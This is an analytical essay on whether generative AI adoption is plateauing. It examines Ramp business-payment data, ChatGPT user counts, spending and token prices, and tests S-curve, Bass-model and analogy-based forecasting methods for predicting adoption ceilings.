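In June 2025 Mousicos linked the apparent levelling off to disappointment with AI, citing an S&P Global finding that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The next month's figures seemed to confirm this, with Ramp reporting its first ever decline, from 42.5 percent in May to 42 percent in June. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian said more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, Holmes reported in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT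 Subscriptions*.

The share rose two points in July. After Ramp updated the software that identifies AI purchases, the June decline shrank from half a point to a tenth of a point, according to *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (Kharazian, 2025) and a later Ramp post. Ramp has published at least three figures for May 2025 (41 percent, 42.5 percent and, after the update, about 41.4 percent), and these revisions were larger than the June decline.

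The second plateau looked more convincing. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) reported that adoption fell 0.7 points in September 2025 and was falling or flat in every industry except technology and restaurants. In late November the investment firm Apollo published charts of the Census and Ramp data under the heading *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025). In December Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put the November share at 45 percent, unchanged from October, and said that a new surge would need better models or early adopters who worked out the best uses for others to copy. By March the share had risen more than five points. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose from 16.7 to 30.6 percent between January and March, which is consistent with better models causing the surge, although the timing alone can't prove it.

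Growth slowed again in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each gained less than half a point, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) described adoption as still growing, but more slowly. (The July figure in the table is higher than August's, so Ramp has probably revised July down since.) The overall share then rose 0.66 points in September and one point in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

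Growth in the share of businesses using AI had slowed, but not stopped, when people announced a plateau in 2025. According to Ramp, the share nearly doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, so it must have started 2025 at a little over 25 percent. That implies a gain of more than three points a month up to May 2025, compared with about one a month in the year to September 2026, when it gained 12.1 points. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* said in mid-2026 that the share was "rapidly approaching 100%", but at a point a month, reaching 100% would take more than three and a half years.

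The share of firms paying for AI can also stay flat from one month to the next while many firms cancel and others subscribe. Of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2024, a little over 80 percent were still subscribers at the end of the year, up from barely half in 2022. If 45 percent of firms were paying and a fifth of those dropped out every year, nine firms in every hundred would have to start or restart each year to keep the share level. Better retention would therefore raise the plateau even if the number of firms trying AI did not increase.

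### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI chooses when to publish ChatGPT user counts, and usually does so at round numbers. The rows up to October 2025 come from statements that OpenAI and its executives made at the time. The last column shows the average time taken to add 100 million users since the previous announcement, rounded to the nearest half-month.

| Announced | Weekly users (millions) | Months per added 100 million |
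| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 100 | – |
| August 2024 | 200 | 10 |
| December 2024 | 300 | 3 |
| February 2025 | 400 | 2.5 |
| March 2025 | 500 | 1.5 |
| August 2025 | 700 | 2 |
| October 2025 | 800 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 900 | 4.5 |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 5 |
| November 2026 | 1,200 | 1.5 |

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. CTV News reported the announcement on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributed the slowdown in autumn 2025 to competition and a user backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 model. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay "the first real sign" that OpenAI was falling short of its own forecasts.

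The target was ambitious, though. To grow from 800 million users in early October to a billion by the end of December, ChatGPT would have had to add 100 million about every six weeks, a pace it had matched only in early 2025. Missing the target is therefore weaker evidence of a slowdown than the intervals in the table, which more than doubled after October.

Those intervals are uncertain too, because a company may announce a milestone well after reaching it. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* dates the 900 million mark to December 2025, two months before OpenAI announced it. If so, ChatGPT took about two months to go from 800 million to 900 million users and about seven more to reach a billion. Whichever date is right, it took almost ten months to add those 200 million users, after adding 300 million in the previous six.

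Growth then sped up again. On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than 60 days earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If both figures are accurate, the count barely moved in August and then grew faster than in any earlier period, though rounding could account for part of that pattern. An S-curve fitted to the counts up to July would have put the ceiling too low, possibly below the level ChatGPT reached three months later.

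The number of people who pay for ChatGPT has grown faster than the number who use it. OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026. By December it had more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. If both counts cover the same kinds of customers, paying users rose by about 70 percent while weekly users rose by a third.

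### One product's curve and the category's

In Ramp's data, the share of customers paying OpenAI peaked in August 2025 and then slipped, while the share paying for any AI kept rising. OpenAI's curve in this data therefore differs from the curve for AI as a whole, although many people treat ChatGPT's curve as the curve for generative AI because it was the first widely used product of its kind.

Anthropic accounted for most of the difference. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 14.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2025 and 44.8 percent did a year later, when 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. The share paying only other AI companies fell from about 30 percent to 12 percent in that year, so much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that already bought AI from someone else. A few of those points come from a change in Ramp's method.

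Many of these businesses kept their other supplier. The shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. A product can therefore stop gaining customers without losing existing ones, even as its rivals grow.

The change in method also makes it uncertain when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4 percent to 32.3, after OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points. The following month Ramp improved its tracking of large companies' purchases and reported 41 percent for Anthropic, up 2.5 points, and 39.5 percent for OpenAI, down 0.1. Those changes imply April shares of about 38.5 percent for Anthropic and 39.6 percent for OpenAI, with OpenAI still ahead. OpenAI's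 apparent slump in April was therefore at least partly due to missing data.

Anthropic's Claude app is also growing faster than ChatGPT, but from a much smaller base. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited by ICTbusiness, counted 56 million monthly Claude app users in the second quarter of 2026, up 640 percent in a year, while ChatGPT grew 62 percent. If ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users, it added around 380 million over that year, compared with Claude's 48 million. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only 5 percent less a month later.

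Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users by July. That figure is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count because it includes people who open the app only once a month, and adding the products' counts together would count many people more than once. Surveys avoid this double counting. In Pew's 2026 survey, 49 percent of American adults used some chatbot and 44 percent used ChatGPT, so rivals had added only about five points to the share of adults who use chatbots. Their effect on how much people use chatbots could be larger.

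### Spending per employee

In mid-2026 Ramp started publishing how much businesses spend on AI per employee each month. The figures cover only firms that pay for AI, and each is the median of its group.

| 2026 | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,400, later about $7,976 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $7,205, later $8,568 |
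| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | about $10,200 |

The median firm spent $11.38 per employee in May, about the price of one seat on a business chatbot plan, according to Ramp. The jump in the median between July and August is partly suspect, because the August figure is a later version than the July one. The top 1 percent consists of a few hundred companies, mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms with venture capital behind them. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A few hundred firms can therefore make total spending rise or fall sharply, whatever the other 99 percent do.

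Larger businesses are the most likely to pay for AI, but those with 100 or more employees spend a median of $3 per employee, compared with $23 at firms with fewer than 25, according to TechInformed. One subscription covers a fifth of the staff at a five-person firm, while a hundred subscriptions cover only 1% of the staff at a company of ten thousand.

Ramp's first estimate showed spending by the top 1 percent falling 9.7 percent in August 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Kharazian calling the new data, which also showed falling prices, a "crack in the AI thesis". Ramp said the drop might instead reflect many engineers taking August off, and warned that late transactions could change the estimate. Late transactions have since raised the August figure by 19 percent, putting it above the last published figure for July. Spending therefore rose in August, unless Ramp has also raised its July figure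 since then.

Spending on AI has also moved between departments. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could classify by department in October, down from a summer peak. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent. Use can therefore level off in one department just before it grows in another, and a curve of total spending would not show either change.

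### Tokens, prices and money

Token spending is the product of three numbers:

spending = number of paying firms × tokens per firm × price per token

If the price falls by 21 percent, token use has to grow by 27 percent to keep spending level. The average price fell by 41 percent between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, and use would have had to grow by about 70 percent to offset that.

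Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, the businesses whose token use Ramp tracks in detail used 37.1 percent more tokens and spent 8.9 percent more on them, so the average price per token must have fallen by about 21 percent. The share of all Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by one percentage point in October, or about 2 percent. Over much the same weeks, then, AI use was almost flat measured by paying customers, growing moderately measured by spending, and growing rapidly measured by tokens. Ramp warns that the token sample doesn't represent its customers' total AI spending, which rose only 1.65 percent in October.

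The average price falls because companies cut their list prices and customers switch to cheaper models. In August, businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable and most expensive model, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Kharazian took this as a sign that firms had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. But firms that won't pay more per token may still buy more tokens, and spending at the top kept rising after that.

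Heavy users don't seem to use cheap models to spend less. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8 percent of AI-buying businesses used platforms offering open and Chinese models in June 2026, and they spent a median of $248 per employee, 23 times the figure for all AI-buying businesses. More than 96 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These businesses were already keen adopters, so the comparison can't show how cheap models would affect an average firm's bill.

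Payment records from Stripe, an online payment processor, cover the sellers' side. Stripe tracks nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI, and their combined revenue rose 103 percent in the year to 8 November 2026, according to *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026). The annual pace was about 80 percent over the latest 13 weeks, down from 140 percent a few months earlier. At 80 percent, revenue doubles in about 14 months. The typical AI business grew by only 41 percent, so large sellers accounted for most of the growth. Stripe's figures are worldwide and include sales to consumers, which may be why they show much faster growth than Ramp's total for October.

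Neither payment records nor user counts measure how much people do with AI. OpenAI has better data on this for ChatGPT. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day than when they started and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall. The message count is more informative, but the six-month figure can only come from accounts opened in October and November 2025, because the data stop in May 2026.

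Whether intensity has a ceiling depends partly on how closely AI use is tied to people's working hours. Software agents that run without supervision could use tokens around the clock, which would spread businesses' token use more evenly across the week. But in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that token use by Ramp's customers is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, as does their card spending, and that the weekend share is not rising. An employee who starts an agent on Tuesday morning and leaves it to work all afternoon would produce the same weekly pattern, so the finding is better evidence of a limit on how often agents run when no one is at work than of a limit on how much AI use each employee can start.

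## How well early figures and analogies predict a ceiling

The people who announced a plateau in business AI use in 2025 were using the early part of an adoption curve to judge where it would end. Forecasters usually do this by fitting a formula to the technology's own early figures or by borrowing the curve of an older product that seems similar. Marketing researchers have tested both methods on products whose later sales they already knew.

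A ceiling predicted from early figures or from an analogy applies to only one measure of use. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys of AI use at work and found estimates for mid-2024 ranging from about 5 to 40 percent. Extending each survey's estimates would give a different ceiling.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers most often use a formula from Bass (1969), *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. In the Bass model, some people buy a new product because of outside influence, such as advertising or press reports, whatever everyone else does. The rest imitate people who already have it. The rate at which new buyers arrive is

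dY/dt = (p + q × Y/K) × (K - Y)

Y is the number of people who have bought so far and K is the ceiling, so K - Y is the number who have yet to buy. The first bracket is the rate at which each of those remaining people buys. It is the sum of p, a constant for outside influence, and q × Y/K, which represents imitation and grows with the share who have already bought. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve, with q as its growth rate.

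*The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) gives the example of a room temperature control unit with a ceiling of 16 million buyers, a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.41. Calculated in whole years, 10 percent of the 16 million, or 1.6 million people, buy in the first year. In the second year imitation raises the rate to 14.1 percent, but 14.4 million people are left, so about 2 million buy. New purchases peak at about 2.5 million in the fourth year, then fall because the shrinking pool of non-buyers outweighs the growing effect of imitation.

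The basic Bass model assumes that the ceiling never moves and that nobody buys twice, so it describes how many people adopt a technology but not how much they use it. It also has a single peak in new purchases, so a forecaster who fits it during a saddle (a slump in sales that later reverses) would mistake the slump for the approach to the ceiling. Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, but predicting the ceiling while sales are still climbing is much harder.

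### Ceilings fitted to part of a curve

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that earlier studies often estimated a ceiling close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data, whichever year that was. They refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent. At that rate, a ceiling estimated when a fifth of people had adopted would be about 40 percent higher if re-estimated when two fifths had.

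An estimated ceiling could drift upwards because the real market was growing. To rule this out, the researchers generated artificial data from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling and fitted the model to those data. The estimates drifted about as much as they had with real data. In conditions typical of marketing work, the fitted ceiling could be 20 percent too low and the imitation coefficient 30 percent too high. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many data points there were and how far adoption still was from its ceiling. Using more flexible models with extra parameters increased the drift in the six innovations where the researchers tried them.

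Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift went in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve was skewed towards early or late buyers. It is therefore risky to correct for the bias by adding a fifth to every estimate.

Logistic fits have a similar problem. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data and arrived at a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error on the ceiling will be under 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule with 95 percent confidence.)

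The rule is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. For example, Pew's ChatGPT figures for American adults run from 18 to 44 percent. That 26-point span is 43 percent of the curve if the ceiling is 60 percent, and less if the ceiling is higher.

Modis estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, and he says every fitting program tends to put the ceiling too low. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the error he should have expected.

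Modis defends the method by arguing that growth fills its niche as long as circumstances stay "natural", meaning that the future brings the same kinds of events as the past. A rival's new product doesn't invalidate a forecast if rivals were already launching products throughout the period the data cover. This is a sensible way to read a fit to AI data, which already includes many releases of better models. But it also lets the forecaster excuse almost any failure. For example, e-reader ownership peaked and then fell, and a forecaster could say either that smartphones were an unnatural event or that e-readers had never been a well-defined niche.

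### A ceiling from three readings

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three readings are enough to determine it. If the readings a, b and c are equally spaced in time, the ceiling is

K = (2abc - b²(a + c)) / (ac - b²)

The formula follows from a property of the logistic curve: the quantity 1/y - 1/K shrinks by the same factor in every equal interval. So (1/b - 1/K)² must equal (1/a - 1/K) × (1/c - 1/K), and solving that for K gives the formula. The same result can be written as

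K = c + a(c - b)² / (b² - ac)

This version shows why early estimates of a ceiling are unreliable. The distance between the last reading and the estimated ceiling depends on the square of the latest gain, so one slow year puts the estimate just above the last reading. The formula also works only if b² is larger than ac, meaning that percentage growth slowed from the first interval to the second. If it slowed only slightly, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can be absurdly high.

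The ceilings below are illustrative calculations from Pew's figures, and Pew did not publish them.

| Share of American adults | Three readings | Calculated ceiling | Later record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an e-book in the past year | 17, 23, 28 | 36% | 25 to 31% |
| Own an e-reader | 10, 19, 32 | 73% | 19% in 2015 |
| Own a tablet | 4, 10, 24 | 220% | cannot pass 100% |

The e-book ceiling is the most accurate of the three, but it is still five percentage points above the highest share in Pew Research Center's *Print books still dominate in the U.S.*, which runs to 2025. The e-reader ceiling gets both the level and the direction of change wrong. For tablets, growth had barely slowed in percentage terms (the share multiplied by 2.5 and then by 2.4), so there was little slowdown from which the formula could estimate a ceiling.

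The calculated ceilings also depend heavily on the dates of the figures. The e-book and e-reader figures come from 2011, 2012 and the first days of January 2014, so they are only roughly evenly spaced, and the e-reader figures don't all cover exactly the same ages. If the second gap were twice as long as the first, instead of equal to it, the calculated ceiling would fall from 36 to 29 percent for e-books and from 73 to 35 percent for e-readers. The true spacing is somewhere between those two cases. A forecaster who had used the longer gap would have looked very accurate on e-books but would still have missed the fall in e-reader ownership.

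The same formula gave a ceiling of about 106 million American music-streaming accounts, but the actual total passed that within a year. This should have been an easy case, because the series was long and its growth had clearly slowed.

### ChatGPT and business payments

The formula can also be applied to the three latest readings in Pew Research Center's ChatGPT series, from 2024 to 2026.

| Age group | Share who use ChatGPT (%) | Calculated ceiling |
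| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 23, 34, 44 | 60% |
| 18–29 | 43, 58, 61 | 62% |
| 30–49 | 27, 41, 55 | 82% |
| 50–64 | 17, 25, 37 | none |
| 65 and over | 6, 10, 19 | none |

A ceiling of 60 percent looks plausible, but it is very sensitive to the 2026 figure of 44 percent. The ceiling would be 50 percent if that figure had been 42, and 80 percent if it had been 46. Pew's new question wording in 2026 could easily have moved that figure by two points.

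The estimated ceiling for under-30s is half a point above their latest reading, because their use rose only three points in the last year. Van den Bulte and Lilien described this pattern, in which the estimated ceiling falls very close to the last observation. The estimate may be right, but the formula would have given nearly the same answer if growth had only paused for a year.

The data give no ceiling for the two older groups because their use grew faster in percentage terms in the second year than in the first. This means only that they are still on the early part of their curve, not that their use will grow without limit.

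The ceilings for separate age groups are also hard to reconcile with a 60 percent ceiling for all adults. If people under 30 are a fifth of adults and those aged 30 to 49 are a third, their ceilings account for about 40 points of the national total. For the total to stop at 60 percent, use among people aged 50 and over would have to level off at an average of about 43 percent. Use in that group is now about 28 percent and accelerating. It could still level off at 43 percent, but the older groups' figures show no sign of this.

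More frequent data don't solve the problem. The share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI was 43.8 percent in September 2025, 50.4 percent in March 2026 and 55.9 percent in September 2026. Together, these figures imply a ceiling of 70 percent. Raising the March figure by half a percentage point lowers the ceiling to 64 percent, and lowering it by the same amount raises the ceiling to 94 percent. Ramp has revised its figures for single months by more than half a point.

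### Borrowing an older product's curve

Before a product goes on sale, companies have no early figures to fit, so they look for an analogy. The best-known success is the forecast for DirecTV, the American satellite television service, which Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) describe in *DIRECTV*. In 1992, before the launch, the researchers asked potential customers whether they intended to subscribe. They took the shape of the curve from an older product, which they called "guessing by analogy". Managers chose cable television in the 1980s over colour television in the 1960s. The forecast matched actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 quite well.

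It is one case with five yearly results to check. The analogy also supplied only the pace of adoption (p and q). Most researchers recommend using analogies this way and taking the ceiling from surveys of intentions, population data or managers' judgment. Lilien and colleagues also advise setting the ceiling from sources other than sales data. They warn that published curves come almost entirely from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows one assumes that the new product won't fail.

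Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran a much larger test in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They fitted a Bass curve to each of 23 consumer electronics products launched in the United States before 1995, including the VCR and the CD player. They then used those curves to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including portable MP3 players, digital cameras and smartphones. They scored similarity on 13 attributes, such as whether a product was portable, whether its main use was entertainment and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy one.

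| Source of the curve's shape | Average error, as a share of the product's mean yearly sales |
| --- | --- |
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, picked with hindsight | 30.1% |
| All 23 older products, averaged | 53.3% |
| The five most similar older products, averaged | 53.4% |
| The most similar older product | 64.9% |
| One older product at random | 69.3% |
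| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Choosing the most similar product as an analogy was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Averaging several products helped, but most of the benefit came from the first five or six. For MP3 players, using the most similar older product gave an error of 73 percent, and averaging all 23 gave 67 percent.

These errors would have been larger in practice, because the researchers gave every method a ceiling estimated from the new product's actual sales. They thought it unreasonable to borrow a ceiling from an older product. Two products can spread in a similar pattern and stop at very different levels. So the forecasts of the path of sales were off by about 50 percent even with a good estimate of the ceiling. Part of the error comes from using a model of first purchases to describe sales, which include replacements,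 but the 13.7 percent in the table's first row suggests that this part is small.

Another cause was that newer products spread faster. Imitation was stronger for products launched after 1995, which nobody could have known that year, and forecasts based on the older products' attributes put q too low by 0.26 on average, when most fitted values lay between 0 and 1. ChatGPT's growth similarly surprised anyone who extrapolated from household technologies. *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, predicts that generative AI will grow much faster than mobile did. It compares the 38 percent of American online adults who had used generative AI three years after ChatGPT's launch with the 68 percent of consumers who had a smartphone as their main phone eight years after the first iPhone. This forecast rests on a single analogy and covers only speed, so it does not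 indicate whether AI's ceiling will match the smartphone's.

Choosing analogies more systematically seems to help with other kinds of forecast. In Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts predicted decisions in eight real conflicts. They listed past cases that resembled each conflict, rated how similar each case was and wrote down how it ended. An administrator then turned these notes into a forecast by a fixed procedure. These structured forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, while the experts' unaided forecasts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the structured forecasts were right 60 percent of the time.

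Those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the method. Predicting which of several decisions someone will make is also easier to score than predicting a percentage. Still, listing several earlier changes of medium and how each ended would have helped people who expected books to follow the same path as recorded music, because they would have had to consider cases in which the old medium kept most of its audience.

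Surveys of intentions, the usual alternative for setting a ceiling, also have weaknesses. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, point out that people can't judge a product they have never seen, and that imitators decide only after hearing about other people's experience. Generative AI is already on sale, which reduces the first problem. But British firms' stated plans in 2025 fell far short of the growth in AI use that followed, so the second problem may be serious. Managers' judgment is no more reliable, because people who work on a product tend to be optimistic about it.

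### Epoch AI's forecast for businesses

Some economic forecasts depend on when AI adoption levels off. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade, with growth returning to trend after adoption saturates. A later or higher ceiling would presumably prolong the boost.

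In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted an S-curve to Ramp's payment data, which then showed nearly 40 percent of businesses paying for AI. The fit, which Epoch AI called naive, reached about 80 percent by 2028.

So far the forecast has held up better than the announcements of a plateau from the same year. Ramp's index stood at 56.8 percent in October 2026 and had been rising by about a point a month. At that pace it would reach the forecast 80 percent in September 2028, which is on time only if "by 2028" means by the end of the year. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI weighted Ramp's figures by industry to match the whole economy, while Ramp's headline index is not weighted this way. Growth on an S-curve would also slow before then, so a steady point a month is an optimistic assumption.

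The forecast is far off for American businesses in general, since the Census Bureau's figure was still only about a fifth of firms in May 2026. Weighting by industry can't remove that gap, and Epoch AI acknowledged that Ramp's customers might be early adopters. Its follow-up five months later, *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), described use of large language models as "roughly on trend", although the reasons for the growth were changing.

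### EMARKETER's slowdown

The market research firm EMARKETER has forecast a slowdown in generative AI use several times, and the level it expects has changed. Its *Generative AI’s rapid growth moderates as users assess the technology’s potential* (2024) reported 100 million monthly users in the United States and growth of 28.6 percent, down from nearly 900 percent the year before. In *GenAI User Forecast 2025*, Bourne (2025) expected yearly growth to fall from 9.8 percent in 2026 to 5.8 percent in 2029. EMARKETER's 2026 forecast, *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, also describes slowing growth.

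| Forecast made in | Users expected in 2026 (millions) | Users expected later (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | up to about 130 | – |
| 2025 | about 128 to 138 | 163 in 2029 |
| 2026 | 152.9 | 164.9 in 2027, 189.3 in 2030 |

The first two figures for 2026 are calculated from EMARKETER's percentages. The 2024 forecast put generative AI users at 40.6 percent of internet users by 2026, and the 2025 forecast implies about 320 million internet users by 2029. The range in the second row is calculated backwards from 163 million, assuming growth of 5.8 to 9.8 percent a year.

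The 2026 forecast reaches in 2027 a level that the 2025 forecast reached only in 2029. EMARKETER nevertheless concluded that saturation was "coming faster than expected", because it expected growth in weekly users to drop from 33.4 percent in 2026 to 8.2 percent in 2027, and growth in Claude's users to drop from 84.2 to 18.2 percent.

Some of the upward revision may come from a broader definition of generative AI use. The 2024 forecast excluded generative AI in Google Search, while EMARKETER's *Generative AI Users* (2026), published in June, counts conversational search tools such as Google's AI Mode. The choice of definition could matter even more in future. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that in 2026 daily use of AI-generated answers within search would be 300 percent more common than daily use of any standalone tool. The ceiling for people who visit a chatbot would then be well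 below the ceiling for people who use generative AI in some form.

A falling growth rate is also weak evidence of a nearby ceiling. Percentage growth falls from the start in any logistic curve, since the rate is r × (1 - y/K) and y is always rising. The 2024 article was right that growth had slowed from 900 percent, but by EMARKETER's own counts, users grew by an average of about 24 percent a year over the next two years. EMARKETER now forecasts growth of 7.8 percent in 2027 and under 5 percent a year after that. This may prove right, but EMARKETER gives no range around its numbers, and the earlier forecasts were too low by 15 million users or more within one to two years. The 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues found that such ranges are also rare in research on new products.

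### Citadel Securities' cost argument

*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses economics instead of a fitted curve to argue for a ceiling. Replying to a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly displaces office workers, it argues that technologies spread along S-curves, and that adoption plateaus because reorganising firms is expensive, regulation arrives and each further use is worth less than the one before. It adds that AI has its own limit, because automating more work requires more computing, which pushes up the price of computing. If computing for a task comes to cost more than a person's labour, firms will leave the task to the person.

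This would be a ceiling on how intensively firms use AI, since a firm that reaches it on its hardest tasks can still use AI for easier ones. It works like the limit that profitability set on the use of hybrid corn in western Nebraska.

Flight (2026) made the argument more specific in April, claiming in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an article for the same firm, that the computing a task needs rises with the square of its complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system's cost in dollars is the square of a task's complexity and a worker's cost is 20 times the complexity. A task of complexity 5 costs $25 with AI and $100 with a worker. At complexity 20 both cost $400, and beyond that the worker is cheaper. This boundary rises as the price of computing falls. If that price fell by 41 percent, as the average price of Ramp customers' tokens did between March and September 2026,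 the boundary would move from 20 to about 34.

The argument therefore depends on whether the cost of using AI for a given piece of work is rising or falling. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (August 2026) accepts that the right measure is the cost of completing a useful unit of work, not the price per token, because better models usually cost more per token. The falling token price therefore does not prove that the work is getting cheaper. But the same article reports that contracts for future use of AI chips were somewhat cheaper than immediate use. If buyers expected a worsening shortage, the contracts should have cost more.

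Citadel's evidence that AI use is already levelling off is weaker. In February it pointed to survey data in which the share of Americans using generative AI daily for work looked stable. That survey counts someone who sends one question a day the same as someone who runs software agents all afternoon. The cost limit applies to the amount of computing people use, which was still growing rapidly in October, according to Ramp's token data.

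## What computers, the internet and electricity add

The older products in those forecasting tests were consumer goods, such as VCRs and CD players, that people bought for one or two purposes. Economists who see generative AI as a general-purpose technology compare it instead with electricity, the computer and the internet. These reached most people in rich countries, and users kept finding new uses for them for decades.

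### What makes a technology general-purpose

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such technologies with the light bulb. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were installing it. Once everyone had it, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but the light bulb no longer raised it further. The dynamo, which generates electric current, mattered for longer because inventors kept finding new machines to run on the current.

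In a later article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the same economists find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI has all three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide adoption, further inventions and continual improvement. Their examples of further inventions include coding assistants and software agents that handle medical paperwork. They also count ChatGPT, because it lets people use models through conversation that they had previously reached through Python programs or a developers' website. As for improvement, a $349 graphics chip in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 chip in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion. The price per calculation fell by an average of more than 20 percent a year over those 17 years.

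The label "general-purpose technology" is of limited help in predicting a ceiling. Wide adoption is one of the tests for the label, so a forecaster who applies it to AI has already assumed a high ceiling. The other two tests are better evidence, because a cheaper or more capable product can attract people who had no use for the old one.

### One survey question, forty years apart

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies. In October 1984, the US government's main employment survey started asking people whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Bick, Blandin and Deming reused these questions, replacing "a computer" with "Generative AI", and put them to more than 10,000 respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey in August and November 2024. For the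 internet, they used the government survey from 2001 to 2009 and estimates by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, from 1995 on.

They then lined the technologies up by years since the first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC of August 1981 for computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and the internet opened to commercial traffic.

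| Years since launch | Use computers | Use the internet | Use generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | – | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | – | 56% |
| 3.5 | – | – | 62% |
| 7 | – | 60% | – |
| 22 | 70% | – | – |
| 26 | – | about 90% | – |

The first AI figure comes from the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, and the later two come from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which publishes the same survey's quarterly results. The working paper estimated use in late 2024 at 39.6 percent. The published estimate is more than five points higher, a difference equal to about half a year's growth, but even the lower figure was nearly twice the internet's at the same age.

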